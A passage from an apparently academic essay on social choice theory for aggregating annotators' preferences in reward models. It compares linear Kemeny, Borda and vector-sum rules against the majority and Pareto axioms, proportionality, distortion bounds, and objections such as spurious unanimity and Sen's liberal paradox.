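A third rule, derived here rather than taken from the literature, satisfies both PO and separability. Before the vote, fix one parameter vector v_σ for each feasible ranking σ, chosen so that v_σ produces σ without ties. When the voters submit their rankings σ₁, …, σ_n, add up the corresponding vectors,

θ = v_σ₁ + v_σ₂ + … + v_σₙ,

and return the ranking that θ produces. If two candidates have the same reward under θ, compare them with a fixed vector w that never ties two candidates. The result is feasible, because θ plus a small enough multiple of w produces it.

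The rule satisfies PO. If every voter ranks a above b, then ⟨v_σᵢ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive for every voter i, so the sum ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive too.

It also satisfies separability. Suppose two groups have sums θ and θ′, and both place a above b. Each group's gap between a and b is positive, or zero with w in favour of a. The merged gap is the sum of these two gaps, so it is also positive, or zero with w in favour of a. Because this holds for each pair separately, the merged group keeps every preference the two groups share, even if they disagree about the rest of the ranking, and a winner they share stays the winner.

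The free triple with a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (0, 1) shows how the rule fails PMC. Use the vectors listed when the triple was introduced, and let three voters submit b ≻ c ≻ a, with vector (2, 1), and two submit c ≻ a ≻ b, with vector (−1, 1). The sum is

3(2, 1) + 2(−1, 1) = (4, 5),

which gives a, b and c the rewards 0, 4 and 5. The rule returns c ≻ b ≻ a, although most voters submitted b ≻ c ≻ a. This violates majority consistency as well.

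Different vectors would not help. Let u and v be any vectors that produce b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, respectively. Both rank c above a, so u + v does too, and b must differ in reward from at least one of them under u + v. If k + 1 voters submit one ranking and k submit the other, the sum is k(u + v) plus either u or v. For large k, b's order relative to that candidate is the same whichever ranking has the extra voter. PMC requires the order to change with the majority, because the two rankings disagree about how b compares with both a and c. The same argument applies to any larger set that contains three candidates not on a line.

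With the vectors in this example, the rule is the Borda count. Each vector gives a voter's first choice a reward one higher than the second choice and two higher than the third, so adding vectors is the same as adding points. More generally, the rule weights each pair by the gap between the two rewards, whereas linear Kemeny counts all pairs equally. *Consistent ranking* draws a similar contrast in ordinary voting between giving points for places, which reflects how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, and Kemeny's rule, which doesn't take into account how far apart the voter places them.

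The designer chooses the gaps, however, and the choice affects the result. In the six-candidate example where the Bradley–Terry reward reversed a unanimous preference, two voters have weights (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0). Summing these vectors directly gives (1, 8), which produces the majority ranking. Scaling them to length 1 first gives a sum of about (−0.51, 1.94), which puts b above a, against the majority. Both versions keep c′ above c, as PO requires. The sum resembles the total utility in a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, but these vectors represent rankings, not measured utilities.

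Winner monotonicity also depends on the vectors. It holds for the Borda vectors but fails if the designer shortens the vector for a ≻ b ≻ c to (−0.1, −0.2). Suppose three voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b. The second and third voters' vectors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), cancel, so a comes first. If the second voter moves a to the top, the sum becomes (−1.2, 0.6) and c comes first. The second voter's new vector puts a above b, but it puts c below a by a much smaller margin than the old one did.

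### Whether one rule can satisfy all three

The table compares the rules, including the restricted version of linear Kemeny. The restricted version still satisfies winner monotonicity, because raising the winner creates no unanimous preference against it.

| Rule | PO | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
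| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to PO | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Vector sum | yes | no | no | depends on the vectors | yes |

None of the three rules satisfies PO, PMC and separability together. Ge and colleagues leave open which axioms are compatible. A literature search in October 2026 found neither a linear rule that satisfies all three axioms nor a proof that none exists.

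Linear Kemeny satisfies all three properties in two special cases. The first is when every ranking is feasible, because it is then the ordinary Kemeny rule. The second is when there are only two features, wherever the candidates lie. To see why the second case holds, suppose every voter prefers a to b. The voters' weight vectors then lie in a half-plane, so we can order them by angle. For any pair on which the voters disagree, the weights that tie the two candidates form a single ray in this half-plane, with the voters who prefer one candidate on one side and the rest on the other. If the number of voters is odd, the middle voter is on the majority's side of every pair, so that voter's ranking is the majority ranking. This ranking is feasible and has a above b, and linear Kemeny returns it. If the number is even, either of the two middle voters agrees with every strict majority, so linear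 Kemeny must do so too and ranks a above b.

With three or more features and some infeasible rankings, giving the pairs different weights might restore PO. Linear Kemeny still satisfies PMC and separability if each pair has a fixed positive weight, because the majority ranking still minimises the total and the merged group's total is still the sum of the two groups' totals. In the 20-candidate example, giving each pair within a group of three a weight of one third restores the unanimous preference, because breaking the unanimous link still adds 6 while breaking any other link now adds 4. It is not known whether every set of candidates has weights that guarantee PO for all profiles.

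## Majority ranking against Borda count and minority shares

When a bare majority of voters share a ranking, PMC requires the rule to output that ranking, however strongly the other voters disagree. Supporters of the Borda count object that a rule should also consider how far apart each voter places two candidates. Supporters of proportional rules object that a group with 40% of the votes should have roughly 40% of the influence.

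### Three voters against two

Take three candidates that do not lie on a line, so that every ranking is feasible. Three voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c and two submit b ≻ c ≻ a. Candidate a beats each rival by three votes to two, and everyone prefers b to c, so the majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. The Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

| Candidate | Points from three voters | Points from two voters | Total |
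|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Borda ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c, which violates both PMC and majority consistency. This is the same profile, with the candidates renamed, on which the vector sum violated these two axioms.

Bradley–Terry fitting gives the same order as Borda count, because unrestricted rewards rank candidates by their wins. On this profile it gives b a reward about 0.31 higher than a's, so it predicts that 58% of voters prefer b to a, although 60% prefer a to b. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley–Terry and Borda orders also agree when developers have unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random and put a small penalty on large rewards.

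*Distributional Preference Learning* calls anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The annotator's identity is one example, so a developer who pools many people's comparisons is using Borda count without having chosen to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to elect Condorcet winners among the defects that reward models inherit this way. It is a defect only if the majority, rather than Borda, is right about profiles like this one.

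Ge and colleagues point out that Borda is not a linear rule. In the earlier example with p at the centre of a triangle, the Borda scores are 6 for p, 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, but no weights can put p first. Anyone who prefers Borda to PMC in the linear model therefore needs a linear substitute, such as the vector sum.

### The case for the majority

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that has three properties. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, restates them for any number of candidates. For two candidates they amount to the following:

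- Anonymity: if voters exchange rankings with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if the candidates trade places in every voter's ranking, they trade places in the result.
- Positive responsiveness: if a voter switches from b to a, then a does not fall relative to b, and a tie becomes a win for a.

The proof is short. By anonymity, only the number of votes for each candidate matters. By neutrality, equal numbers must give a tie. By positive responsiveness, one switch to candidate *a* breaks that tie in *a*'s favor, and further switches to *a* cannot undo the win.

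May's theorem supports PMC only if each pair in a longer ranking should be treated like a two-candidate election. That assumption is IIA, which supporters of Borda reject. The Borda count is also majority rule when there are two candidates, so the theorem does not favour either side once there are three or more.

Another defence treats voting as a way to find the truth. The economist Peyton Young argued in 1988 that Condorcet had understood majority voting in this way. Suppose that one ranking is correct and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, making errors independently. A ranking that agrees with k of the 15 pairwise votes in the example then has a likelihood proportional to

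pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ.

The most likely ranking is the one with the most agreements, and Kemeny's rule returns it. Here a ≻ b ≻ c agrees with 11 votes, b ≻ a ≻ c with 10 and b ≻ c ≻ a with 9. Whenever a majority ranking exists, it has the most agreements, so on this reading PMC requires a rule to return the most likely ranking.

Young also noticed that the most likely ranking need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best. To find the probability that b is best, one adds up the probabilities of both rankings that start with b. If all six rankings are equally likely before the vote, the example gives:

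| Chance of judging a pair correctly | Probability that a is best | Probability that b is best |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 44% |
| 70% | 62% | 37% |

Candidates a and b are equally likely to be the best when p is about 59%. Below that, b, the Borda winner, is more likely to be the best, even though a ≻ b ≻ c remains the most likely single ranking. So if a developer mainly wants the best response and annotators are only slightly better than chance, the estimation argument supports Borda.

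The estimation argument is also a poor fit for the intended use of PMC, because there may be no correct ranking to estimate when people disagree about values.

### Maskin's case for Borda

Maskin argues that Arrow's IIA condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from using any information about the strength of preferences. In the example, all three voters who prefer a to b rank them next to each other, while the two who prefer b to a place c in between. If those two voters move c to the bottom and submit b ≻ a ≻ c, the Borda scores become 8 for a and 7 for b, so a overtakes b. No voter has changed their mind about a and b, so Borda count violates IIA. Maskin thinks the change is reasonable, because the two voters' rankings no longer give evidence of a strong preference for b over a.

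To justify that inference, Maskin imagines an outside spectator who knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates. The voter's three utilities come from an unknown joint distribution that is exchangeable, so permuting the candidates leaves it unchanged. The expected gap between a and b is then larger when c lies between them than otherwise. For example, if the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their expected values from highest to lowest are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The expected gap is 1/2 with c in between and 1/4 otherwise. The total expected gap is then 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the two voters who prefer b, and 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 for the three who prefer a.

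Maskin replaces IIA with a weaker condition, modified IIA. Take two profiles in which every voter

1. orders a and b the same way in both, and
2. places the same number of other candidates between a and b in both.

The collective order of a and b must then be the same in both profiles. IIA demands this whenever the first requirement holds.

Modified IIA still excludes plurality voting, which ranks candidates by first-place votes and is notorious for spoilers. Maskin's example uses the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump ≻ Kasich ≻ Rubio, 25% rank Rubio ≻ Kasich ≻ Trump, and 35% rank Kasich ≻ Trump ≻ Rubio. Trump has the most first-place votes, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% group moves Rubio to the bottom and puts Kasich first, Kasich wins. Nobody places Rubio between Trump and Kasich before or after the change, so under modified IIA the change cannot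 affect how those two are ranked.

The theorem concerns rules that accept every profile of strict rankings and return a collective ranking, possibly with ties. It assumes a continuum of voters, so a profile records what share of them submits each ranking. Besides accepting every profile and satisfying modified IIA, the rule must satisfy anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and two further conditions:

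- Ranking consistency: this is separability for first place only, so when groups with the same strict ranking merge, its top candidate stays first.
- Continuity: if a ranks at least as high as b in each of a sequence of profiles, it also does so in the limit.

A rule has all these properties if and only if it is the Borda count. Maskin leaves open how far the result extends to a finite number of voters.

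Part of the proof applies to the example. Suppose voters may submit only a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a or c ≻ a ≻ b. When each ranking has a third of the voters, the profile is symmetric, so a and b must tie. (If a came above b, renaming the candidates in a circle would also put b above c and c above a.) Two thirds of these voters prefer a to b. Everyone who prefers a to b ranks them next to each other, and everyone who prefers b to a has c in between, so under modified IIA the order of a and b depends only on the share who prefer a. They therefore tie whenever that share is exactly two thirds, and positive responsiveness puts b above a when it is smaller. In the example the share is three fifths, so b comes first.

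### Modified IIA against PMC

PMC conflicts with modified IIA even without the other conditions in Maskin's theorem. Let five voters submit these rankings:

- voters 1 and 2: a ≻ b ≻ c
- voters 3 and 4: b ≻ c ≻ a
- voter 5: c ≻ a ≻ b

Now compare this profile with three others.

1. If voter 5 switches to a ≻ b ≻ c, three of the five voters submit that ranking, so PMC puts a above b. The switch leaves voter 5's a directly above b, so modified IIA requires a above b in the original profile too.
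2. If voters 3 and 4 switch to a ≻ b ≻ c instead, four voters submit that ranking, and PMC puts b above c. Both voters had b directly above c before and still do, so b must be above c in the original profile.
3. If voter 5 switches to b ≻ c ≻ a, three voters submit that ranking, and PMC puts c above a. Voter 5 has c directly above a in both rankings, so c must be above a in the original profile.

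The three requirements form a cycle, so no ranking meets them all. A supporter of PMC therefore has to reject Maskin's condition as well as Arrow's.

The linear model provides a reason to reject it. Maskin's inference about strength assumes that the spectator cannot tell the candidates apart, but in linear social choice their features are known. Place a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (0, 1), give the three voters weights (−1, −2) and the two voters weights (2, 1), and add a fourth candidate a′ at (−0.1, 0.1). Each voter ranks a′ directly below a:

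- three voters: a ≻ a′ ≻ b ≻ c
- two voters: b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ a′

With three points for a first place, the Borda scores are now 11 for a, 9 for b, 6 for a′ and 4 for c. Adding a′, a near-copy of a that everyone considers slightly worse, has moved a from second place to first, although it provides no new information about how strongly the three voters prefer a to b. The number of candidates between two others depends partly on which responses the developer happened to sample, and language models often produce near-copies. Such copies do not change the majority's preference between a and b.

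Maskin answers an objection of this kind by supposing that society chooses the rule before it knows which candidates will arise, so every candidate looks alike. But a developer can choose in advance a rule that uses the distances between candidates once they are known. Modified IIA excludes such a rule because it allows only the number of candidates ranked between the two being compared to matter, regardless of where those candidates lie.

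Under Borda, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three voters in the original example submit a ≻ c ≻ b instead of a ≻ b ≻ c, the scores are 6 for a, 5 for c and 4 for b, so their favourite wins. Under a rule that satisfies PMC, a comes first when they report truthfully, so they have no need to misreport.

### Voters who do better by staying away

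The Borda count, unlike majority methods, guarantees that a voter who joins an election never changes the winner to a candidate they like less. If the winner changes from x to y, the new ballot must have given y more points than x, so the voter prefers y. The same argument applies to the vector sum.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four candidates and at least 25 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that elects a single winner has a profile in which some voter can get a winner they prefer by not voting. Voting theorists call this the no-show paradox.

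PMC does not imply Condorcet consistency, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Moulin's proof can, however, be adapted so that it needs only PMC. Take four candidates that do not lie in one plane, so that all 24 rankings are feasible, and start with 15 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a ≻ e ≻ b ≻ c |
| 3 | a ≻ e ≻ c ≻ b |
| 5 | e ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a |
| 4 | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e |

Suppose that a rule satisfies PMC, that joining never gives a voter a worse first-placed candidate, and that the rule ranks b first here. Suppose six voters with b ≻ e ≻ a ≻ c then join one at a time. Each joins when their favourite is already first, so b must stay first. But after all six have joined, e beats b by 11 votes to 10, a by 11 to 10 and c by 17 to 4. The majority ranking is now e ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c, so PMC puts e first. The rule therefore cannot have ranked b first.

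The same method excludes the other candidates in the table. The rows with 19 voters describe the electorate after four people with the ranking c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ e join the original 15.

| Electorate | Candidate supposed first | Voters added | New majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 voters | b | 6 with b ≻ e ≻ a ≻ c | e ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c |
| 15 voters | c | 8 with c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ e | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e |
| 15 voters | e | 4 with e ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c | a ≻ e ≻ b ≻ c |
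| 19 voters | a | 6 with a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ e | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ e |
| 19 voters | c | 4 with c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ e | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e |

With the original 15 voters, only a can come first. The four voters who then join prefer only c to a, so joining gives them a worse first-placed candidate unless a or c comes first. The last two rows exclude both. Any rule that satisfies PMC, including LCPO and linear Kemeny, must therefore sometimes give a voter a worse first-placed candidate because that voter took part.

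A majoritarian can reply that the paradox matters little for training data. To exploit it, an annotator would have to know nearly everyone else's ranking and recognise a rare kind of profile. The paradox is also an objection only to how the rule behaves across different electorates. Within each electorate, if some ranking has majority support on every pair, the rule still returns it. But under Borda a developer can truthfully tell annotators that their answers can only help their side, which would be false under PMC.

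### A 60–40 split

So far the dispute has been about the strength of preferences. A different complaint is that PMC can leave a large minority with no influence at all. Suppose three voters have weights (1, 0) and two have weights (0, 1), and there are five candidates:

| Candidate | Features | Place for three voters | Place for two voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| b | (8, 7) | 2 | 3 |
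| c | (7, 8) | 3 | 2 |
| e | (0, 10) | 4 | 1 |
| f | (−1, −1) | 5 | 5 |

The two groups agree that f is worst and disagree on all six pairs of the other candidates. PMC requires a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f, which is the larger group's ranking. The result would be the same if the two voters in the smaller group had not voted. The Borda count also returns this ranking. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (2025) describes both Kemeny's rule and the Borda count as heavily majoritarian.

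#### Squared Kemeny

The squared Kemeny rule counts how many pairs a ranking orders differently from each voter, squares that number, and chooses the ranking with the smallest total. Squaring makes one large disagreement cost more than several small ones. These are the totals for the feasible rankings that keep f last:

| Ranking | Disagreements with each of the three | Disagreements with each of the two | Total of squares |
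|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f | 0 | 6 | 72 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f | 1 | 5 | 53 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e ≻ f | 2 | 4 | 44 |
| c ≻ b ≻ e ≻ a ≻ f | 4 | 2 | 56 |
| c ≻ e ≻ b ≻ a ≻ f | 5 | 1 | 77 |
| e ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ f | 6 | 0 | 108 |

Moving f up would add a disagreement with all five voters, so the rule returns b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ e ≻ f. This ranking agrees with the larger group on four of the six disputed pairs and with the smaller group on two, which is the closest split to 60–40 possible without ties. Averaging the voters' weights gives (0.6, 0.4), which produces the same ranking. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* characterises the rule by a proportionality axiom and reports that the rule behaves much like a mean in experiments.

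*Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, however, constructs profiles in which a group is large enough to deserve representation but the squared Kemeny ranking gives it none. Like any average, the squared Kemeny ranking can be far from some of the voters' rankings.

The majoritarian reply is that three of the five voters would vote to replace the compromise with their own ranking. Overruling them requires a reason for favouring the other two, and the rankings alone do not show that those two care more. If the weights measured utility on a common scale, the average rewards of 6 for a and 7.6 for b would provide such a reason. But weights of (0, 1) and (0, 0.01) produce the same ranking, and with the second vector the average would favour a.

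#### Proportional choice among favourites

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for proportionality in the language model's responses rather than in a ranking. Their method returns a policy, which assigns a probability to each response. If a share w of the voters ranks a response first, the policy must choose it with probability at least αw, where α is a positive number that may depend on the profile. At α = 1, the probabilities equal the shares.

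Kim and colleagues prove that two standard methods, ordinary reward maximisation and Nash learning from human feedback, fail this axiom however small α is. Reward maximisation selects the Borda winner if nothing keeps the model close to its starting point. Nash learning selects a lottery that no other lottery beats in expected pairwise votes, a rule voting theorists call maximal lotteries. When two candidates have support just over and just under one half, both methods choose the slightly more popular one every time, so a tiny change in the shares can flip the whole policy. The same change can flip a ranking under PMC.

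Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and selects that voter's favourite, is perfectly proportional. But pairwise totals do not always determine how many voters rank each alternative first. Every pair is tied if half the voters submit a ≻ b ≻ c and half c ≻ b ≻ a, and also if half submit b ≻ a ≻ c and half c ≻ a ≻ b, but a has half the first places in the first case and none in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the set of first-place shares compatible with the comparisons and choose a policy close to it. Another setting lets developers move the policy toward the Condorcet winner.

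The linear model can remove this ambiguity. In the five-candidate example, everyone ranks f last, and only six feasible rankings do so. Of these, only a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ e ≻ f has a above b, and only e ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ f has e above c. Since 60% of voters prefer a to b and 40% prefer e to c, exactly 60% hold the first ranking and 40% hold the second. A proportional policy would choose candidate a 60% of the time and candidate e 40% of the time.

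No linear reward can express that preference for the two favourites. If both a and e had higher rewards than both b and c, the sum of the two weights would have to be negative, because the features of a and e add up to (10, 10) and those of b and c to (15, 15). A negative sum gives f a positive reward and at least one of a and e a negative one, so f would rank above a candidate that all five voters prefer to it. Proportionality among favourites, which concerns a different kind of output, therefore cannot replace PMC as a standard for linear rankings.

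The majoritarian can also object to the policy itself. In expectation, the proportional policy gives the three voters a reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the two voters 0.4 × 10 = 4. Always choosing b, which is neither group's favourite, would be better for both, giving them 8 and 7, but an axiom based only on first places can't account for this. The proportional policy is also hardly a compromise for some questions, such as whether to help with a dangerous request, where it would give one answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise.

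### Lost average welfare

A utilitarian would judge a rule by the average utility of its winner, but comparisons are poor evidence of that average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that omit it. The omission slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. If the only choice is whether to mention the grant, Borda count makes the same decision as the majority.

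They also prove that if every voter answers each comparison according to their true preference, no learning method can guarantee a reward that ranks candidates by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility a method can lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If voters always answer according to their true preferences, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. For example, suppose 60% of voters value a at 0.01 and b at 0, while 40% value b at 1 and a at 0. The majority choice, a, gives an average utility of 0.006, while b gives 0.4. The ratio grows without limit as the majority's utility for a approaches 0.

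Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds by assuming that answers are partly random. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))),

where σ is the logistic function and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With β = 5, someone with the largest possible gap in utility chooses the better option 99.3% of the time. In the example just given, the 60% who barely care choose a only about 51% of the time, while the 40% almost always choose b. Candidate b wins about 69% of all comparisons. The noise in people's answers therefore contains information about how much they care.

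Even so, some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many candidates. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. For Borda, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to its square.

| β | Guarantee of maximal lotteries | Proven upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
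| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Borda's true value may be lower than this upper bound, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the guarantee of maximal lotteries.

The gap widens when the tuned model has to stay close to the original one, as developers normally require. The distortion of reward-based tuning can then grow exponentially in β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a popular response c, which the original model almost never produces. So the tuned model must in practice choose between a and b, but their rewards mainly reflect how each does against c. A tiny minority that loves b can push b's reward above a's, even though a has a far higher average utility. Nash learning from human feedback keeps its guarantee because it compares the permitted policies directly.

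These results support majority ranking over Borda count. Maximal lotteries, the rule with the best possible distortion guarantee, choose a candidate with certainty if it wins more than half of its comparisons with every rival. But these are majorities of noisy comparisons, whereas PMC, as Ge and colleagues define it, uses majorities of people. In the 60–40 example, most comparisons favour b while most people prefer a. PMC also fixes every place in the ranking, while the distortion bounds concern only which response the model gives.

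The majoritarian can go further and deny that average utility is the right measure. Averaging requires a common scale for weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and choosing that scale is a contested value judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues regret the outcome in the Pell Grant example, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each person once on each pair avoids deciding whose strong preferences are genuine, but it treats a mild preference and a desperate need alike.

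## Objections to Pareto optimality

Majoritarians and supporters of the Borda count disagree about PMC, but both accept Pareto optimality. The argument for it is that if every voter prefers a to b and a rule still ranks b higher, moving a above b would please everyone. This argument doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, so it avoids the comparisons of preference strength that the two groups disagree about.

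Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, replies that PO gets much of its appeal from two other principles. One is the democratic principle that a government should carry out what its citizens unanimously decide. But citizens can vote tactically for a candidate they do not prefer, so a unanimous decision is not the same as a unanimous preference. The other favours whatever makes everyone better off. But people can prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker prefers to go on smoking. Mongin concludes that a shared preference binds an outside observer only if people also share their reasons for it.

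### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Mongin calls agreement without shared reasons "spurious unanimity". His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. All the citizens want the bridge, some because they dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it, and the rest because they value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact.

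Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a numerical example. Two gentlemen can fight a duel or call it off. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who expects to win with probability p has an expected utility of

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

from the duel, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each believes that his own chance is at least 85%. Both therefore prefer the duel, and PO requires society to rank it above no duel.

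Their beliefs contradict each other. If the first man wins with probability q, his expected utility is 6q − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6q. These add up to −4 for every q, so if the two men agreed on q, at least one would expect −2 or less.

| Beliefs | First man's expected utility | Second man's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives himself 85% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both give the first man 50% | −2 | −2 |
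| Both give the first man 85% | 0.1 | −4.1 |

Mongin describes the general pattern. Suppose option a leads to outcome c if an event E happens and to c′ if it does not, while option b does the reverse. The expected gain from choosing a over b is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)].

The product is positive when both factors have the same sign, so two people with opposite beliefs and opposite tastes can both prefer a.

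Such cases also make aggregation difficult. Mongin proved in 1995 that if society, like each individual, must maximise expected utility, PO leads to a form of dictatorship when people's beliefs and tastes differ in this way. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces similar theorems about less precise beliefs to the same cause. Gilboa and colleagues avoid the result by applying PO only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Society's utilities and probabilities are then each a linear combination of the individuals'. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) instead exclude the duel by requiring that there be a single belief that, if everyone held it, would justify the unanimous preference for each of them.

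Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In a version of Mongin's example, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew white thinks the other probably did not, and answers "odd" with 90% confidence. If both give this answer, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. This problem is known as complementary ignorance, and *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that it also affects the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues. Letting the two people hear each other's answers solves the problem in this example, because both will then say "even".

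None of this counts against PO over rankings if the voters agree about what the candidates are, as they do in the linear model. The duel can be described by two features, the first man's probability of winning, q, and the second man's, 1 − q, and no duel by (0, 0). The men's weights on these features are (1, −5) and (−5, 1). For any shared q, at least one of them prefers no duel, so they can never both rank the duel above no duel.

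Linear voters can still agree for opposite reasons. Suppose response a has one more unit of detail and one more unit of humour than response b, and two voters have weights (3, −1) and (−1, 3). One likes the detail and puts up with the humour, while the other does the reverse. PO seems right in this case, although Mongin argues that spurious unanimity can also occur under certainty. Response a scores 2 points more than b for each voter and under any average of their weights. In the duel, by contrast, averaging the men's utilities and beliefs separately gives an expected utility of −2. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler explain the difference by arguing that tastes can't be wrong, whereas if two beliefs are incompatible, at least one person may be mistaken.

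The same objection applies when annotators rank responses by their likely effects. Two people may prefer the same policy advice because they predict opposite results from it. A neural network uses the same features for the response for both people, so a linear model would represent their agreement as a shared taste, even though it comes from conflicting forecasts.

### Unanimity against individual rights

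Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, describes a conflict that involves no uncertainty. Some matters, such as the colour of your own walls, should be yours to decide even if a majority disagrees. Sen requires only that at least two people each have one pair of options on which their own preference settles the collective order.

In his example, Prude and Lewd have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (p), Lewd reads it (l) or nobody does (n). Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings:

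- Lewd: p ≻ l ≻ n
- Prude: n ≻ p ≻ l

Prude reads the book in outcome p, Lewd reads it in l, and nobody reads it in n. Lewd would enjoy seeing Prude forced to read the book, and Prude would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it, so both prefer p to l and PO ranks p above l. The choice between p and n is Prude's to decide, and Prude prefers n, so n must rank above p. The choice between l and n is Lewd's to decide, and Lewd prefers l, so l must rank above n. Together these rankings form the cycle p ≻ l ≻ n ≻ p.

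The same conflict arises in the linear model. Let the first feature be 1 if Prude reads the book and 0 otherwise, and let the second be the same for Lewd, so n is (0, 0), p is (1, 0) and l is (0, 1). Weights of (2, 1) produce Lewd's ranking and (−1, −2) produce Prude's. Prude's right requires θ₁ < 0, Lewd's right requires θ₂ > 0, and PO requires θ₁ > θ₂. No θ satisfies all three conditions, so Sen's objection applies to PO over rankings.

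A defender of PO can answer that people may give up their rights. If both insist on theirs, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, which both like less than p. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that a right should lapse when insisting on it would backfire like this. Prude's right then lapses, and p ≻ l ≻ n satisfies both PO and Lewd's right. Another reply, in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, is to apply PO to the choice of a code of rights and then let people act as they wish within it. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can recur even if each person may describe the options from their own perspective.

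Gibbard's solution is hard to use for a reward model because annotators don't usually bargain with one another. A simpler solution is to leave private matters out of the collective ranking. For example, if users can each choose the tone of the replies they receive, the developer does not need to rank tones for everyone. Sen's example is therefore a good reason to limit what the collective ranking covers, but a weaker reason to ignore unanimous preferences about the rest.

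### Answers that may not express preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether annotators' answers express preferences. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording. Among annotators' paired ratings of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

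Unanimity among such answers may not reflect a shared preference. If annotators choose at random, three of them agree on a pair a quarter of the time, and five agree one time in 16. PO still requires the output ranking to follow their choice. Chance agreement is rare in larger groups, but group size protects less against errors that people share. If the wording leads each annotator to choose a particular option 90% of the time, five annotators all choose it 59% of the time.

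Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence of a shared tendency. The less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But majorities are easier to overturn than unanimous verdicts, so we can't infer from that figure how often a unanimous preference would disappear.

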